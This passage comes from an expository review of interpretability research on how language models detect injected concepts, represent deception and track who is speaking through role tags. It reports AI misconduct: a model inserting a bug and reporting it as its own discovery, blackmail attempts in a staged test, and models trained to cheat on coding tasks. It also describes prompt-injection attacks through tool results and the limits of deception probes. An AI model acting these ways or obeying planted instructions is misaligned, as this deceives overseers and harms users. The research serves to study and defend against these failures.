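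This result requires less self-knowledge than it may seem to. Attention heads already carry information about earlier words to later tokens, and an instruction to think about a word may lead them to carry more information about that word. People have a similar difficulty, since trying not to think of a white bear makes them think of one.

The Jacobian lens offers tentative evidence that models detect such failures. When Anthropic's researchers told a model not to think about a concept, the concept usually appeared in the lens anyway. The word "damn" also appeared, in 82% of trials with the finished assistant and 30% with the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. "Damn" never appeared when they asked the model to think about the concept. The word may reflect the failure, or only the instruction.

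### What a model notices about an injection

Models report that a concept has been injected more often than they name it correctly. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's first experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of coherent answers, but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Neither model reported an injection in any of the 80 trials without one.

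Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses might have been similar to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance without identifying its content, and then fill in a typical noun.

They support this by changing one ability without the other. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it reported an injection about as often as before, but mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in a middle or late layer. This suggests that correct answers come largely from the injection pushing the model to talk about the concept as it answers. Correct guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones.

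Even the detection results need some discounting, because injections also seem to bias Qwen toward saying yes. With injections at many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. At one of the better layers, it said it felt as though it had hands in 29% of coherent answers and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. At the better layers, it reported injections into itself more often than it made any of these other claims, so some detection remains after allowing for the bias.

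In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and compared its answers about injections with its answers to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections pushed both sets of answers towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount, so the comparison gave no evidence that the model had detected the injections.

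Yet the same model could often locate an injection. When Hahami and colleagues injected a concept over one of ten sentences and asked which one, the model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A bias towards "yes" cannot explain this accuracy. But the model succeeded only when the injection was in its first few layers, where changing the internal state is similar to changing the input, so it may have just picked out the sentence that looked odd.

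*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. By default, a group of features that the paper calls gates pushes the model to answer "No". An injection activates many other features, each sensitive to a different kind of disturbance, and these suppress the gates. When the researchers restored the gates' normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

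Naming the concept depended much less on the gates. When Macar and colleagues began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model finish it, the model named the right concept in 57.7% of trials with the gates suppressed and in 46.2% with the gates reset. Detecting a thought and naming its concept therefore rely mostly on different parts of the model, as Lederman and Mahowald's results suggested.

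Training as an assistant seems to create the ability to detect injections. The base version of Gemma reported injected thoughts about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been an injection. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, training on good answers alone did not produce reliable detection, which first appeared after a training stage that compares preferred answers with rejected ones.

Models also seem to retain some information about the content. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only during the first exchange of a conversation and removed the injection before asking about it. The model therefore had to rely on its stored states from the first exchange. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt also explained how a model might access its earlier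 states, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then asked the model to choose the injected concept from a list of nine. With the most favourable prompt, it identified "programming" in 99.9% of cases and "death" in 89%, but never identified "cats" or "bread". Its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. A mechanism that detected only the presence of a disturbance could not tell the concepts apart. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection may simply have made some words more likely, without the model recognising that a concept had been injected.

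Experiments with the Jacobian lens give this reply some support. Anthropic's researchers split each concept's pattern into the part made up of lens directions, which accounted for only 6% to 7% of its variance, and the rest. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and before it named its choice, they replaced one part of that concept's pattern with the same part of another's. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the lens part, but in only 5% when they swapped the rest. Reports of injected thoughts also depended mainly on the lens part. Models thus report a concept mainly through states that make them more likely to say its name, so a correct report does not show that the model has recognised where the concept came from.

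### Reading about deception and deceiving

The same ambiguity matters more when the concept is a kind of behaviour. Developers want a probe that detects when a model is deceiving its user, but a model also has to represent deception when it summarises a fraud trial. The probe therefore has to respond to the model's own conduct rather than to the topic of the text. This difference comes closest to ownership.

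To build such a probe, researchers often tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. They put the same factual statement into the model's turn in both cases, then train the probe to tell from the internal states which instruction the model received. This controls for the wording of the answer, but the model does not choose to deceive in these examples, so the probe could learn to detect that the instruction was about deception.

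Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one. The standard probe averaged 0.69 across ten datasets (guessing would give 0.5). On one set of lies told under pressure it scored 0.37, so it tended to rate the honest answers as more deceptive.

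Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probe variants and found that the wording of the instructions accounted for 71% of the differences in performance, while the choice of factual statements accounted for less than 3%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. However, they describe earlier work in which such probes flagged fiction and role play as deceptive. A model writing a villain's lines isn't deceiving its user, so these false alarms suggest that the probes respond at least partly to pretence or invention.

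A more direct test would vary topic and conduct separately. The model would summarise a swindler's confession and report the weather, each once honestly and once dishonestly. A probe for conduct should respond to both dishonest answers and to neither honest one. False alarms on fiction are only indirect evidence of how a probe would do on this test.

A probe can also perform well when the model it examines has not deceived anyone. *AgentDecept* (2026) trained probes on the internal states of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records of tasks carried out by another, Google's Gemini. A probe for falsification reached an AUC of 0.979 on these records. It caught 56.8% of falsifications when its threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed 1%. The probe may be useful for checking Gemini's work, but the result does not show that it would recognise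 GLM's own falsifications, because GLM was processing actions that Gemini had taken.

The Jacobian lens has a similar problem. In Anthropic's tests, the word "fake" appeared in three quite different situations:

| Model | What the model was doing | Words in the lens | What they probably describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Reading search results that a tester had invented | "fake", "injection", "fraud" | The text |
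| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reading emails in a staged test of whether it would blackmail someone | "fake", "fictional" | The situation |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Deciding to insert a bug into a program and report it as a discovery | "panic", "fake" | Its own act |

The lens lists words without showing how they relate to one another or to the model. If the list includes "fake", a researcher has to work out from the surrounding text what is fake, though interventions can help. When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words in the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. This supports the reading that the words referred to the test itself, and that recognising the test had helped restrain the model.

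Training documents can blur the difference further. Anthropic's researchers examined a model trained first on invented documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then on coding tasks where it learned to cheat. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and applied the lens at the start of its answers. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were already common in the lens output after training on the documents alone, and almost absent in a comparison model that had not seen the documents. The documents may already have given the model a tendency to cheat, or they may only have linked coding with cheating as a subject.

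According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same internal directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the assistant. An active direction for desperation therefore does not by itself show that the model is acting out of desperation, because the model may have just read a message from a desperate user.

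Some of what a model represents while reading belongs to the assistant's side of the conversation. In one test, a user mentioned taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol and added that all the pain was gone. In the base model, the lens showed words that describe what the user wrote ("pain", "now" and "feels") for both doses. While the finished assistant was still reading the same sentence, the lens showed "safe" for the normal dose, and "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose, a judgement that the user had not made.

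## How models represent who is speaking

Developers use role tags to show a model how much authority each piece of text has. Text under the system tag sets out the model's task, and text under the user tag contains requests to carry out. If their instructions conflict, the system's take priority. Text under the tool tag, such as a search result or a web page, is information to use but not to obey. The reasoning tag marks the model's own working, which the model should trust and act on. The tags therefore mainly indicate which text the model should follow, though the reasoning tag also indicates which text is the model's own.

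Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trace role tags to a habit of early users. A model that received only "What is 1+1?" might continue with "What is 2+2?", so people typed "User:" and "Assistant:" to show that an answer should follow. Developers later replaced these labels with tags that software inserts and users cannot write themselves. The old labels worked because models could infer a speaker from ordinary text. Models may still do this even when a tag identifies the speaker, much as people infer the source of a memory from its features.

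### Measuring whether models keep instructions and data apart

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a measure based on behaviour. In one of their examples, the model has to say whether a text about a product launch is positive, negative or neutral. The researchers add the sentence "Tell me what a group of crows is called", either to the instructions or to the text. The model should answer the question in the first case and ignore it in the second. The separation score measures how much the two outputs differ:

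separation = average of *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) )

Here *s* is the task, *d* the data and *x* the added sentence. *g*(instructions, data) is the model's probability distribution over outputs, and *D* measures the difference between two distributions. A model that joined its instructions and data into one string would score zero, because its input would be the same in both versions.

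Researchers can't calculate this score directly, since a model has far too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore gave each added sentence a witness, a word that is very unlikely to appear unless the model has carried out the sentence. For the crows, the witness is "murder". The practical score uses only the items where the model shows that it can carry out the sentence:

separation score = items with the witness only when *x* is in the instructions ÷ all items with the witness when *x* is in the instructions

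The dataset contains 9,160 such items. None of the models tested achieved high separation. Llama 3 8B, for example, called the product text negative and then said that a group of crows is called a murder. Better prompts and further training either helped little or made the models less useful. The added sentences were harmless, so these failures were unrelated to whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

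A model may score low because it did not register that the sentence was data, or because it registered this and answered anyway, and the score does not distinguish the two. Good behaviour is ambiguous too. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-3.5 to resist users who try to override the system message. They then placed the same override in either the user message or the system message, where it has authority. The trained model refused in 99.8% of cases when the override was in the user message and in 99.2% when it was in the system message. Before the training, the figures were 100% and 74%. The training had apparently taught the model to distrust certain wording wherever it appeared, which made it less sensitive to roles.

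Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless examples only, so that it could not succeed by memorising attacks. It learned other shortcuts. It relied on the type of task, so its outputs stayed largely the same when they swapped the contents of the system and user messages. It also treated the earliest text as the system's. In one test, the system message asked the model to check a password and answer "Yes" or "No", while the user's message told it to say something else. The model ignored the user's instruction every time, but it did so less than half the time when a few general sentences were added before the password rule. Changing only the position numbers of the tokens, so that the rule seemed further from the start, also made the model less likely to ignore the user's instruction.

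### Probes trained on identical text

Ordinary conversations cannot show whether a model's internal states depend on the role tags or on the style of the text. Users mostly write questions and requests, while a model's reasoning has its own vocabulary and clipped sentences. A probe trained on such conversations could identify every role by style alone.

Ye and colleagues removed this confound by making five copies of each of 250 web text passages and wrapping each copy in a different role tag: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool. The copies contained the same words, so a probe could tell them apart only by the tag. Random filler text kept the copies at comparable positions. At each layer, the researchers trained a probe to estimate the probability of each role from a token's residual-stream vector, excluding the tag tokens.

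They then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored an average of 85% as reasoning in the middle layer, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's answers. When the researchers removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the entire conversation inside user tags, it scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text. The answers scored 96% as assistant text with the correct tags and 92% in both other conditions.

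Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with 200 conversations and four models. This time they put everything inside tool tags, as happens when an agent reads a web page containing a request that sounds like a user's.

| Model | User's messages under user tags: scored as user text | Same messages under tool tags: scored as user text | Same messages under tool tags: scored as tool text |
|---|---|---|---|
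| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The wrong tag lowered the score for user text by only 3 to 12 percentage points. The pattern was similar across layers, so later layers did not seem to correct the earlier representation of the speaker.

For the system role, position mattered more than style. Ye and colleagues scrambled untagged conversations and inserted a correctly tagged system message 100 tokens from the start. In gpt-oss-20b, the system message scored about 5% on the probe for system text, while the untagged text at the very beginning scored close to 100%. This fits the shortcut that Wang and colleagues found in another model's behaviour. The probe scores also helped predict which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow when the system and user instructions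 conflicted, with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a prediction based on token count.

### Whether style and tags share one representation

Ye and colleagues conclude that a model has a single feature for "this is my reasoning", which both the tag and the style activate. The way they trained the probes does not establish this. As a simplification, suppose that a token's vector is the sum of three parts, one for the content, one for the style and one for the tag. A probe with weights *w* for the reasoning role then computes:

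*w* · *h* = *w* · content + *w* · style + *w* · tag

The content and style terms were the same in all five copies of each training passage, so they could not help the probe choose between roles, but training did not push them towards zero either. A probe trained on neutral text therefore measures how far a state has moved in the direction that a tag moves neutral text. Reasoning-like style may move the state further in that direction than the tag does, even if the model also represents the tag separately in directions that the probe does not measure.

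Untagged reasoning scored as reasoning and untagged answers scored as answers, which suggests that the style term is related to roles. The experiments support the claim that a role's typical style and its tag shift the model's state in a similar direction, and that style usually has the larger effect. Ye and colleagues describe the finding similarly in their plain-language write-up, saying that tags and style project to the same linear direction. Their paper goes beyond this finding when it states that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model.

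Other evidence suggests that some record of the tag survives. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 13 of 25 open models mark messages in their own role even when the text is identical, and that gpt-oss-20b can recognise its own. Researchers could look for this record directly by training a probe on conversations in which every style appears under every tag, as Devbunova did with the purpose and format of test questions. If the probe could identify the tag regardless of style, the model would be representing tag and style separately.

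The choice of probes and models may also have favoured a strong result. Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations. Style and tag agree there, so this rule may have selected probes that respond to style. The tomato conversation is also a favourable case because, as they note, user and assistant text are linearly separable in more models than reasoning is, and gpt-oss-20b separates all the roles unusually well.

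Role confusion predicts behaviour, since models obeyed planted text more often when the probes scored it higher for a role with authority. The paper's first author, replying to critics online as charlescye, says early steering results looked good but were not robust. He thinks the probe directions are downstream of the model's internal sense of role, so they measure it but don't cause it. The probes therefore pass the readout test but have not passed the intervention test.

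His case for causation borrows a different argument from economics. In one experiment, the planted command stayed the same and only the text around it changed. The probe scores and the model's obedience rose and fell together. Any hidden factor behind both would have to respond to real role tags and to the surrounding text, and also influence obedience. He argues that such a factor would amount to the perceived role itself. This assumes that the surrounding text affects obedience only through the perceived role, but the text could also make the command seem more relevant to the task. He acknowledges that in the experiments on imitated reasoning, the scores did not predict success among texts of the same style, so those results may partly reflect other differences between styles.

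### Misreading a role and ignoring it

A model that follows an instruction in an email may have represented the instruction as coming from its user. Or it may have correctly represented the email as the source and followed the instruction anyway. In the first case, developers need to make roles clearer to the model. In the second, the model already has the information but does not use it.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, found evidence for the second explanation. They recorded the internal states of eight open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, during simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which some tool results contained planted instructions. They trained linear probes to detect, from a model's internal state just before it responded, whether the latest tool result contained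 such an instruction. The best probes reached AUCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on types of attack, tasks and agent instructions absent from their training, while random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59. The researchers also found the signal in the two base models they tested, so it did not depend on assistant training.

The models still obeyed many of the instructions. Dong and colleagues read Qwen3-8B's written reasoning in 634 cases where the probe had correctly detected a planted instruction. In 47.0% of them, the reasoning explicitly identified the risk, but the model did nothing to protect itself. In another 30.9%, the reasoning did not mention the risk. The first group is difficult to explain as misreading, because the risk was stated in the reasoning.

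A model may detect an instruction without correctly identifying its source. Dong and colleagues investigated what their probes had detected by asking the models to choose between pairs of opposite statements and comparing the answers with the probe scores. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-27B, the statement whose answers best matched the scores was that a tool's output contained a directive about how the model should respond. This statement identifies both the instruction and its true source. But the researchers placed the question at the start of the model's reasoning, which may have prompted the model to work out something it would not otherwise have considered.

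The defence they tested supports the same conclusion. When the probe detected a planted instruction, software inserted a short reminder to watch for such instructions at the start of the model's reasoning. On the hardest tasks, Qwen3-8B then obeyed 2.9% of the planted instructions instead of 47.2%. Giving the reminder at every turn, without the probe, reduced the rate to 3.6%, but the model then completed fewer ordinary tasks. The model could evidently distinguish which instructions to disregard once it was prompted to check, much as people in Kelman and Hovland's experiment regained their distrust when reminded of the source.

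Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five ways of reading planted instructions from internal states. They gave two open models 2,000 prompts with planted instructions and separated the cases in which the model obeyed from those in which it did not. They then measured how well each method distinguished either group from the same 1,000 harmless prompts:

| What the method reads | Qwen3.6: obeyed | Qwen3.6: not obeyed | Gemma 4: obeyed | Gemma 4: not obeyed |
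|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of a planted instruction, at the last token of the prompt | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Attack-related concepts in the Jacobian lens | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Attention moving away from the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Resemblance of the planted text to system text (role probe) | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Planted instruction in the external text (Dong and colleagues' method) | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

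The first two methods worked better when the model did not obey, while the other three worked better when it did. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the first two detect whether the model recognises an attack, which helps it resist, while the others detect whether the planted text is influencing the answer. They also cite BASIS, a study in which a detector identified every planted instruction but was much worse at predicting which ones a model would obey, with an AUC of 0.71. A detector trained to predict obedience reached an AUC of 0.95.

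These results do not settle which explanation is right. The instructions that the models obeyed may have been less conspicuous than the others, which would lower the scores of any method that looks for conspicuous attacks. Gupta and Tembey also adapted the role probe to measure resemblance to system text, while Ye and colleagues had measured resemblance to user text and reasoning. But the last row of the table is hard to explain by misreading alone, because the models' states registered the planted instructions well in the cases where the models obeyed.

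Both explanations may hold at different points in the text. The role probes read the tokens of the planted text, where the style of the words may dominate. Dong and colleagues read a later token, where attention can have combined the words with the message's tag. A model could then represent an order as user-like at first, represent its true source at a later token, and act on the earlier representation. Researchers could test this by asking models that obeyed an order who gave it, and checking whether correct answers correlate with the later representation.

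Models can also confuse roles without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe cases in which Claude wrote something that sounded like a user's command in its own answer and later treated it as a real instruction from the user. Mistaking who wrote the text leads the model to comply with it, which can let an agent give itself permission to act. Resisting an attack doesn't prove that a model reads roles correctly. Newer closed models mostly resist planted text that older ones mistook for their own reasoning, but Ye and colleagues think they do so by trusting reasoning less in general, including their own.

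### Marking data from the first layer

If models use style and position to identify the speaker because the role tags are a weak signal, developers could give models a stronger one. To do this, Wang and colleagues trained a model with a large gap between the position numbers of the system's tokens and those of the user's, while keeping the order within each message. The model then relied less on task type and closeness to the start of the input.

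Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. In an ordinary model, the word "send" has the same embedding in a user's request as in an email. ASIDE leaves the embeddings of instructions unchanged and rotates those of data by 90 degrees. It divides each embedding into pairs of numbers and changes every pair in the same way:

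(*a*, *b*) → (−*b*, *a*)

The rotation keeps the vector's length. It also places the new vector at right angles to the old one, since *a* × (−*b*) + *b* × *a* = 0. Each token therefore has two clearly different embeddings that show its function, without any additional parameters.

A model that has learned only the original embeddings must be trained to use the rotated ones. Zverev and colleagues trained six base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary tasks with inputs and answers, none of which contained an attack. For comparison, they trained the same models without the rotation, marking the instructions and the data with special tokens and a written explanation. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 percentage points for Llama 2 7B, the smallest gain, and by 44.1 for Mistral 7B, the largest. The models remained about as useful, except that Mistral did worse on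 one of the two usefulness measures.

ASIDE also made models less likely to obey planted instructions. The average rate at which they obeyed fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. On a test of whether users can persuade a model to break its rules, the average success rate did not change.

Probes on Llama 3.1 8B help explain the improvement. With ASIDE, a probe could perfectly distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens before the first layer, as the rotation guarantees, and separation stayed high in later layers. In the ordinary model, a probe could distinguish them reliably only after several layers. But the information must also last and affect what the model does. An earlier method, ISE, adds a learned vector to the embeddings of data. It also allowed perfect separation at the start, but separation dropped to about the ordinary model's level by the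 later layers, and ISE did not consistently improve the separation score.

Zverev and colleagues also looked for a direction that represents "this is an instruction". In the ordinary model, it was active on 12% of data tokens and on 39% of the tokens in added sentences such as the one about crows. With ASIDE, the figures were 5% and 15%. The wording of a command can still lead the ASIDE model to represent data as an instruction, but less often.

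An intervention on the trained ASIDE model showed that the rotation itself affects compliance. When the researchers gave the added sentences the embeddings of instructions and left everything else unchanged, the model carried out those sentences almost twice as often. Unlike the role probes, this experiment changed the internal mark of a text's function, and compliance changed as predicted.

The method works only if the software can identify in advance which text is data. An email program can mark every incoming email as data. In an open conversation, where a user message may mix requests with pasted text, the software cannot reliably identify which tokens to rotate. Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges with a fixed division between instructions and data, so it is unclear how well the rotation would work in longer conversations, where the input also includes the model's earlier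 answers.

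## Whether models mark and recognise their own messages

Whether a model treats its earlier answers as its own is a question about ownership, and "its own" can mean three things. A text is in the model's role if it appears under the assistant tag. The model generated the text if software picked the words from the model's predictions. And the model stands by the text if it acts consistently with it or defends it. An ordinary answer usually meets all three conditions, but other texts do not:

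| Text | In the assistant role | Generated by the model | Should the model stand by it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary earlier answer | Yes | Yes | Yes, until new evidence arrives |
| A prefill | Yes | No | Only if it agrees with it |
| An answer that the user pastes into a later message | No | Yes | Yes, until new evidence arrives |
| An answer that the model has corrected | Yes | Yes | No |

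### A mark on messages in the assistant role

Li and colleagues tested the effect of the role alone. They used 150 short, neutral texts, such as a description of three entries on a ledger page, and placed each one in an assistant, a user or a system message. The texts contained no instructions, no role names and no "I" or "you", so the three versions of each text differed only in how the chat template marked the role. The models under test had not generated any of the texts, so authorship could not explain a difference between versions.

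The researchers describe the internal state at each token as a sum:

*h* ≈ *c* + *u* (only in assistant messages) + *ε*

Here *c* is the content, *ε* is everything else, and *u* is the self-index, an offset that sets the assistant's messages apart. If *u* is large, the user and system versions of a text lie close together and the assistant version lies further away. The distance ratio measures this:

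*R* = *D*(user, system) ÷ average of *D*(assistant, user) and *D*(assistant, system)

If the user and system versions are 1 unit apart and the assistant version is 4 units from both, the ratio is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 for the assistant role and 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6 for the user role. A layer carries the self-index if the assistant role has the smallest ratio of the three in at least 80% of the 75 test texts. A model has a self-index if at least one layer after the first third of its depth carries it.

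Thirteen of 25 open models met this condition. In Qwen3.8-27B, a model from Alibaba, the assistant version was distinct from the others in all 64 layers and in every test text. From the first third of a message to the last, the difference between the assistant version and the others kept 99% of its size, while the difference between the user and system versions shrank by half.

Li and colleagues compared the effect of moving a text from the user role to the assistant role with the effect of changing one ordinary word before the text, such as "hospital" to "school". In models that recognise their own messages, changing the word altered the next-token predictions by a median of 8% as much as changing the role did. In models without a self-index, the figure was 81%.

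The researchers then asked each model whether the model, the user or the system had written the message. They counted a model as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either user or system messages. Seven models met this threshold, and all seven have a self-index. The table shows their answers after reasoning, except for MiMo, which answered directly. It also includes GLM-4.6V-Flash, which narrowly missed the threshold.

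| Model | Layers with the self-index on the message text | "You" for assistant messages | Highest rate of "you" for another role |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 25 of 36 | 97% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64 of 64 | 96% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 of 24 | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 38 of 48 | 66% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 of 45 | 46% | 3% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 32 of 32 | 35% | 12% |
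| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 64 of 64 | 17% | 5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 40 of 40 | 9% | 0% |

If recognition were unrelated to the self-index, the probability that all seven models would fall among the thirteen would be 0.004. This calculation treats the models as independent, although some come from the same developer.

The boundary is also less sharp than the count suggests. EXAONE has the self-index in every layer but labelled only 17% of assistant messages as its own. Moonlight has no self-index under the rule requiring 80% of texts, but it has one if the threshold is 70%. It was slightly more likely to answer "you" for the assistant version in 136 of the 150 texts. Clear recognition seems to require a self-index, but even a strong one does not guarantee it.

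Training must play a part, because Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no self-index. Li and colleagues suspect that the mark develops when developers train models as agents, which need to keep their own records apart from everything else, but have not yet tested this by comparing a model before and after such training.

### Removing and installing the mark

To test whether models use the mark, Li and colleagues edited it. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant version of a text differs most from the user version. They then replaced a state's values along those directions with the values from the other version:

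*x* ← *x* + (*yB* − *xB*)*B*ᵀ

Here *x* is the original state, *y* is the state of the same text in the other role, and the columns of *B* are the eight directions. Removal gives an assistant message the values of a user message, and installation does the reverse. The words and the tags stay the same.

The table shows how much of the gap between the two rates of "you" each edit closed. A value above 100% means the edit overshot.

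| Model | "You" before editing: assistant / user message | Removal | Installation | Removal along random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, answering directly | 80% / 4% | 100% | 65% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after reasoning | 97% / 0% | 99% | 71% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% / 0% | 99% | 60% | −6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% / 0% | 97% | 52% | −1% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% / 9% | 130% | 126% | 36% |
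| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% / 5% | 90% | 103% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% / 0% | 100% | 9% | −2% |

After removal, the models almost never claimed assistant messages as their own. After installation, they claimed messages under the user tag, though GLM-5.3-Flash rarely did so. The models could still read and do arithmetic after these edits. They reported the last number in the message and multiplied two numbers correctly at least 93% of the time.

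The comparison with random directions is weaker than it looks, because eight random directions contain very little of the difference between the two versions, and replacing the values along them therefore changes the state much less. The better evidence is that the edits worked both ways and left the other answers intact.

A model might use the mark only to answer questions about authorship. Li and colleagues therefore had the models play a number-guessing game in which no one asks who wrote what. One player, the setter, chooses a secret number and the other guesses it. After the rules, the message "I'm the setter for this game" appears under either the assistant tag or the user tag. The user then says it is the model's turn. The model should reply "Go ahead" if the setter message was its own, and guess a number if it was the user's.

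MiMo and EXAONE almost always acted as the setter, no matter who had made the announcement, so the researchers did not edit them in this test. The other models chose the right role before they were edited. Each played under two versions of the rules, which differed by one sentence about how to handle questions outside the game.

The edits worked best in gpt-oss-20b. Removal lowered the share of games in which the model acted as the setter by 36 to 53 percentage points, depending on the rules, and installation raised it by 56 to 72 points. In gpt-oss-120b, which understood only one version of the rules well enough for its results to count, removal made the model act as the guesser instead of the setter in every game.

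Qwen3.8-27B was less consistent. When it answered directly, removing the eight directions had no effect on its role, although the same edit had ended its claims to have written messages. When it reasoned first, the removal lowered the share of games in which it was the setter by 41 points under one version of the rules and by 4 under the other. The model must therefore choose its role partly from information outside those directions. No edit in any model shifted the role opposite to the expected direction, and random directions shifted it by at most 2 points.

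The game is better evidence about ownership than the question is, because a model can play correctly only by acting on a commitment that the assistant appears to have made. Acting on such a commitment is part of standing by a text.

### What the mark responds to

Chat templates often distinguish earlier assistant messages from other messages by more than the role name. Qwen3.8-27B's template puts an empty reasoning block before each one, and the gpt-oss template adds a tag for final answers. Li and colleagues tested whether the models relied on this formatting.

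Without the empty block, the probability that Qwen3.8-27B claimed an assistant message as its own fell from 0.79 to 0.10 when it answered directly. The self-index remained in only 9 of the 64 layers, all in the first fifth of the model. When the model reasoned first, the self-index remained in 51 layers and the model still claimed 63% of assistant messages. The gpt-oss models depended less on formatting. When the researchers hid the extra tokens from later tokens, gpt-oss-20b's claims fell from 77% to 61%, and gpt-oss-120b's from 97% to 94%.

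Li and colleagues argue that formatting cannot be the whole explanation. Installation works in user messages, which have no extra formatting, and two models, phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B, have a self-index without extra formatting. But installation shows only that a model uses the mark, not what normally produces it. Neither phi-4 nor Granite-4.1-30B recognises its own messages, and all seven models that recognise theirs have templates with extra formatting.

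Gemma 4 31B is a better counterexample. Its template adds only the name of the role, and it recognised its own messages when they answered a user's request, as assistant messages normally do, but not when they opened the conversation. Models therefore seem to use whatever cues are available, so a small change in how software formats the conversation history could stop a model from recognising its own answers.

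### Neutral text and conflicting style

The self-index seems to contradict Ye and colleagues, whose role probes indicated that models identify a speaker more by style than by tag. Both studies included gpt-oss-20b. In Li and colleagues' test, it never identified a user message as its own, but the role probes scored user-like text as the user's even under a tool tag.

The choice of texts explains most of the difference. Li and colleagues used the same neutral text in every role, so content and style cancel out when one version is subtracted from another:

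*h*(assistant) − *h*(user) ≈ effect of the assistant tag − effect of the user tag

Any consistent effect of the tags then becomes visible, even if it is small compared with the effect of style. Ye and colleagues instead put style and tag in conflict. Both findings can be true if tags have a reliable effect that a strong style can outweigh.

In the models with a self-index, the assistant's messages are distinct from the user's and the system's, which are close to each other. A model could therefore be good at telling its own messages from outside text but poor at telling a user's messages from a web page. This cannot be the full explanation, because Ye and colleagues also found that the assistant's answers still scored as assistant text when placed under user tags.

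Which tokens researchers examine may matter too. The role probes read the text of a message, while edits to the self-index in the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models had most of their effect at the tokens that close it.

A direct test would put one of gpt-oss-20b's typical answers under the user tag and a typical user request under the assistant tag, then ask the model who wrote each. If it goes by style rather than by tag, the self-index determines its attribution only when the style gives no clue. That would be uncommon in practice, since few real messages are as neutral as a description of a ledger page.

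### Recognising text by its predictability

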